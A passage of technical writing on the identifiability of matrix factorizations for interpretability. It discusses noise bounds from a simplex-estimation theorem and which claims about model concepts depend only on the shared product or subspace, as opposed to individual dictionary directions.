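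More data does not necessarily remove the error caused by noise. *Scalable Minimum-Volume Simplex Estimation with Non-asymptotic Analysis* (Li, Guo and Zeng, 2026) studies points drawn uniformly from a simplex, where each corner is a concept. It guarantees an error of at most δ when the noise is at most of order δ²/(r − 1). So for noise of size σ, the smallest error it can guarantee is about √((r − 1)σ), however many tokens there are.

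The guarantee also holds only above a minimum sample size, which is of order 10¹¹ for eight concepts and, by the same formula, more than 10²⁵⁰ for 100. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this minimum is far beyond practical sample sizes, but their method worked well in experiments with up to 10⁸ points. The theorem covers an idealized version of the method, not the network they trained. It also assumes uniformly distributed points, which contain some of every concept, whereas the codes in interpretability are usually sparse.

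### What every exact factorization shares

All exact factorizations have the same product, WH = X. If r also equals the rank of X, every dictionary spans the same subspace, as Laurberg and colleagues point out, because its columns form a basis for the column space of X. These two facts are enough to support many claims about a model.

| Claim | What has to be the same in every factorization |
|---|---|
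| Replacing the activations with WH leaves the model's output unchanged | The product |
| The activations on these texts vary in 100 dimensions | The subspace |
| A linear classifier can predict sentiment from the codes | The subspace |
| Removing everything in the dictionary's span removes an ability | The subspace |
| This group of neurons represents baseball | Baseball's direction |
| This token contains no baseball | Baseball's codes |
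| Deleting baseball from this token changes the answer | Baseball's direction and its code on this token |

The classifier depends only on the subspace because the mixing matrix Q cancels. Weights v on the codes h give the same predictions as weights Qᵀv on the codes Q⁻¹h. PCA codes for the same subspace would work equally well. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but it is not evidence that the factorization found the model's own concepts. A classifier with a penalty on its weights, or one limited to a single code, can perform differently on different factorizations.

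Some claims about a group of concepts can be tested even when the individual directions are ambiguous. For example, a dictionary might contain "dog" and "labrador", or "dog" and "dog plus labrador". Both pairs span the same plane, so removing that plane has the same effect in either case. A researcher can therefore test whether the model depends on this information without choosing between the dictionaries, but the test cannot separate the effect of "labrador" from that of "dog".

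If r exceeds the rank, the dictionaries need not share a subspace. In the four-by-four example of Laurberg and colleagues, one dictionary spans three dimensions and the other four. An SAE wider than its layer usually spans the whole space, so two such SAEs share a subspace regardless of which concepts they contain.

Approximate fits can also span different subspaces, even when their errors are equal. A researcher can check for this by comparing the subspaces from several runs, without pairing their columns. If the subspaces agree while the columns do not, claims that depend only on the subspace are still reasonable, but claims about single concepts need more evidence.
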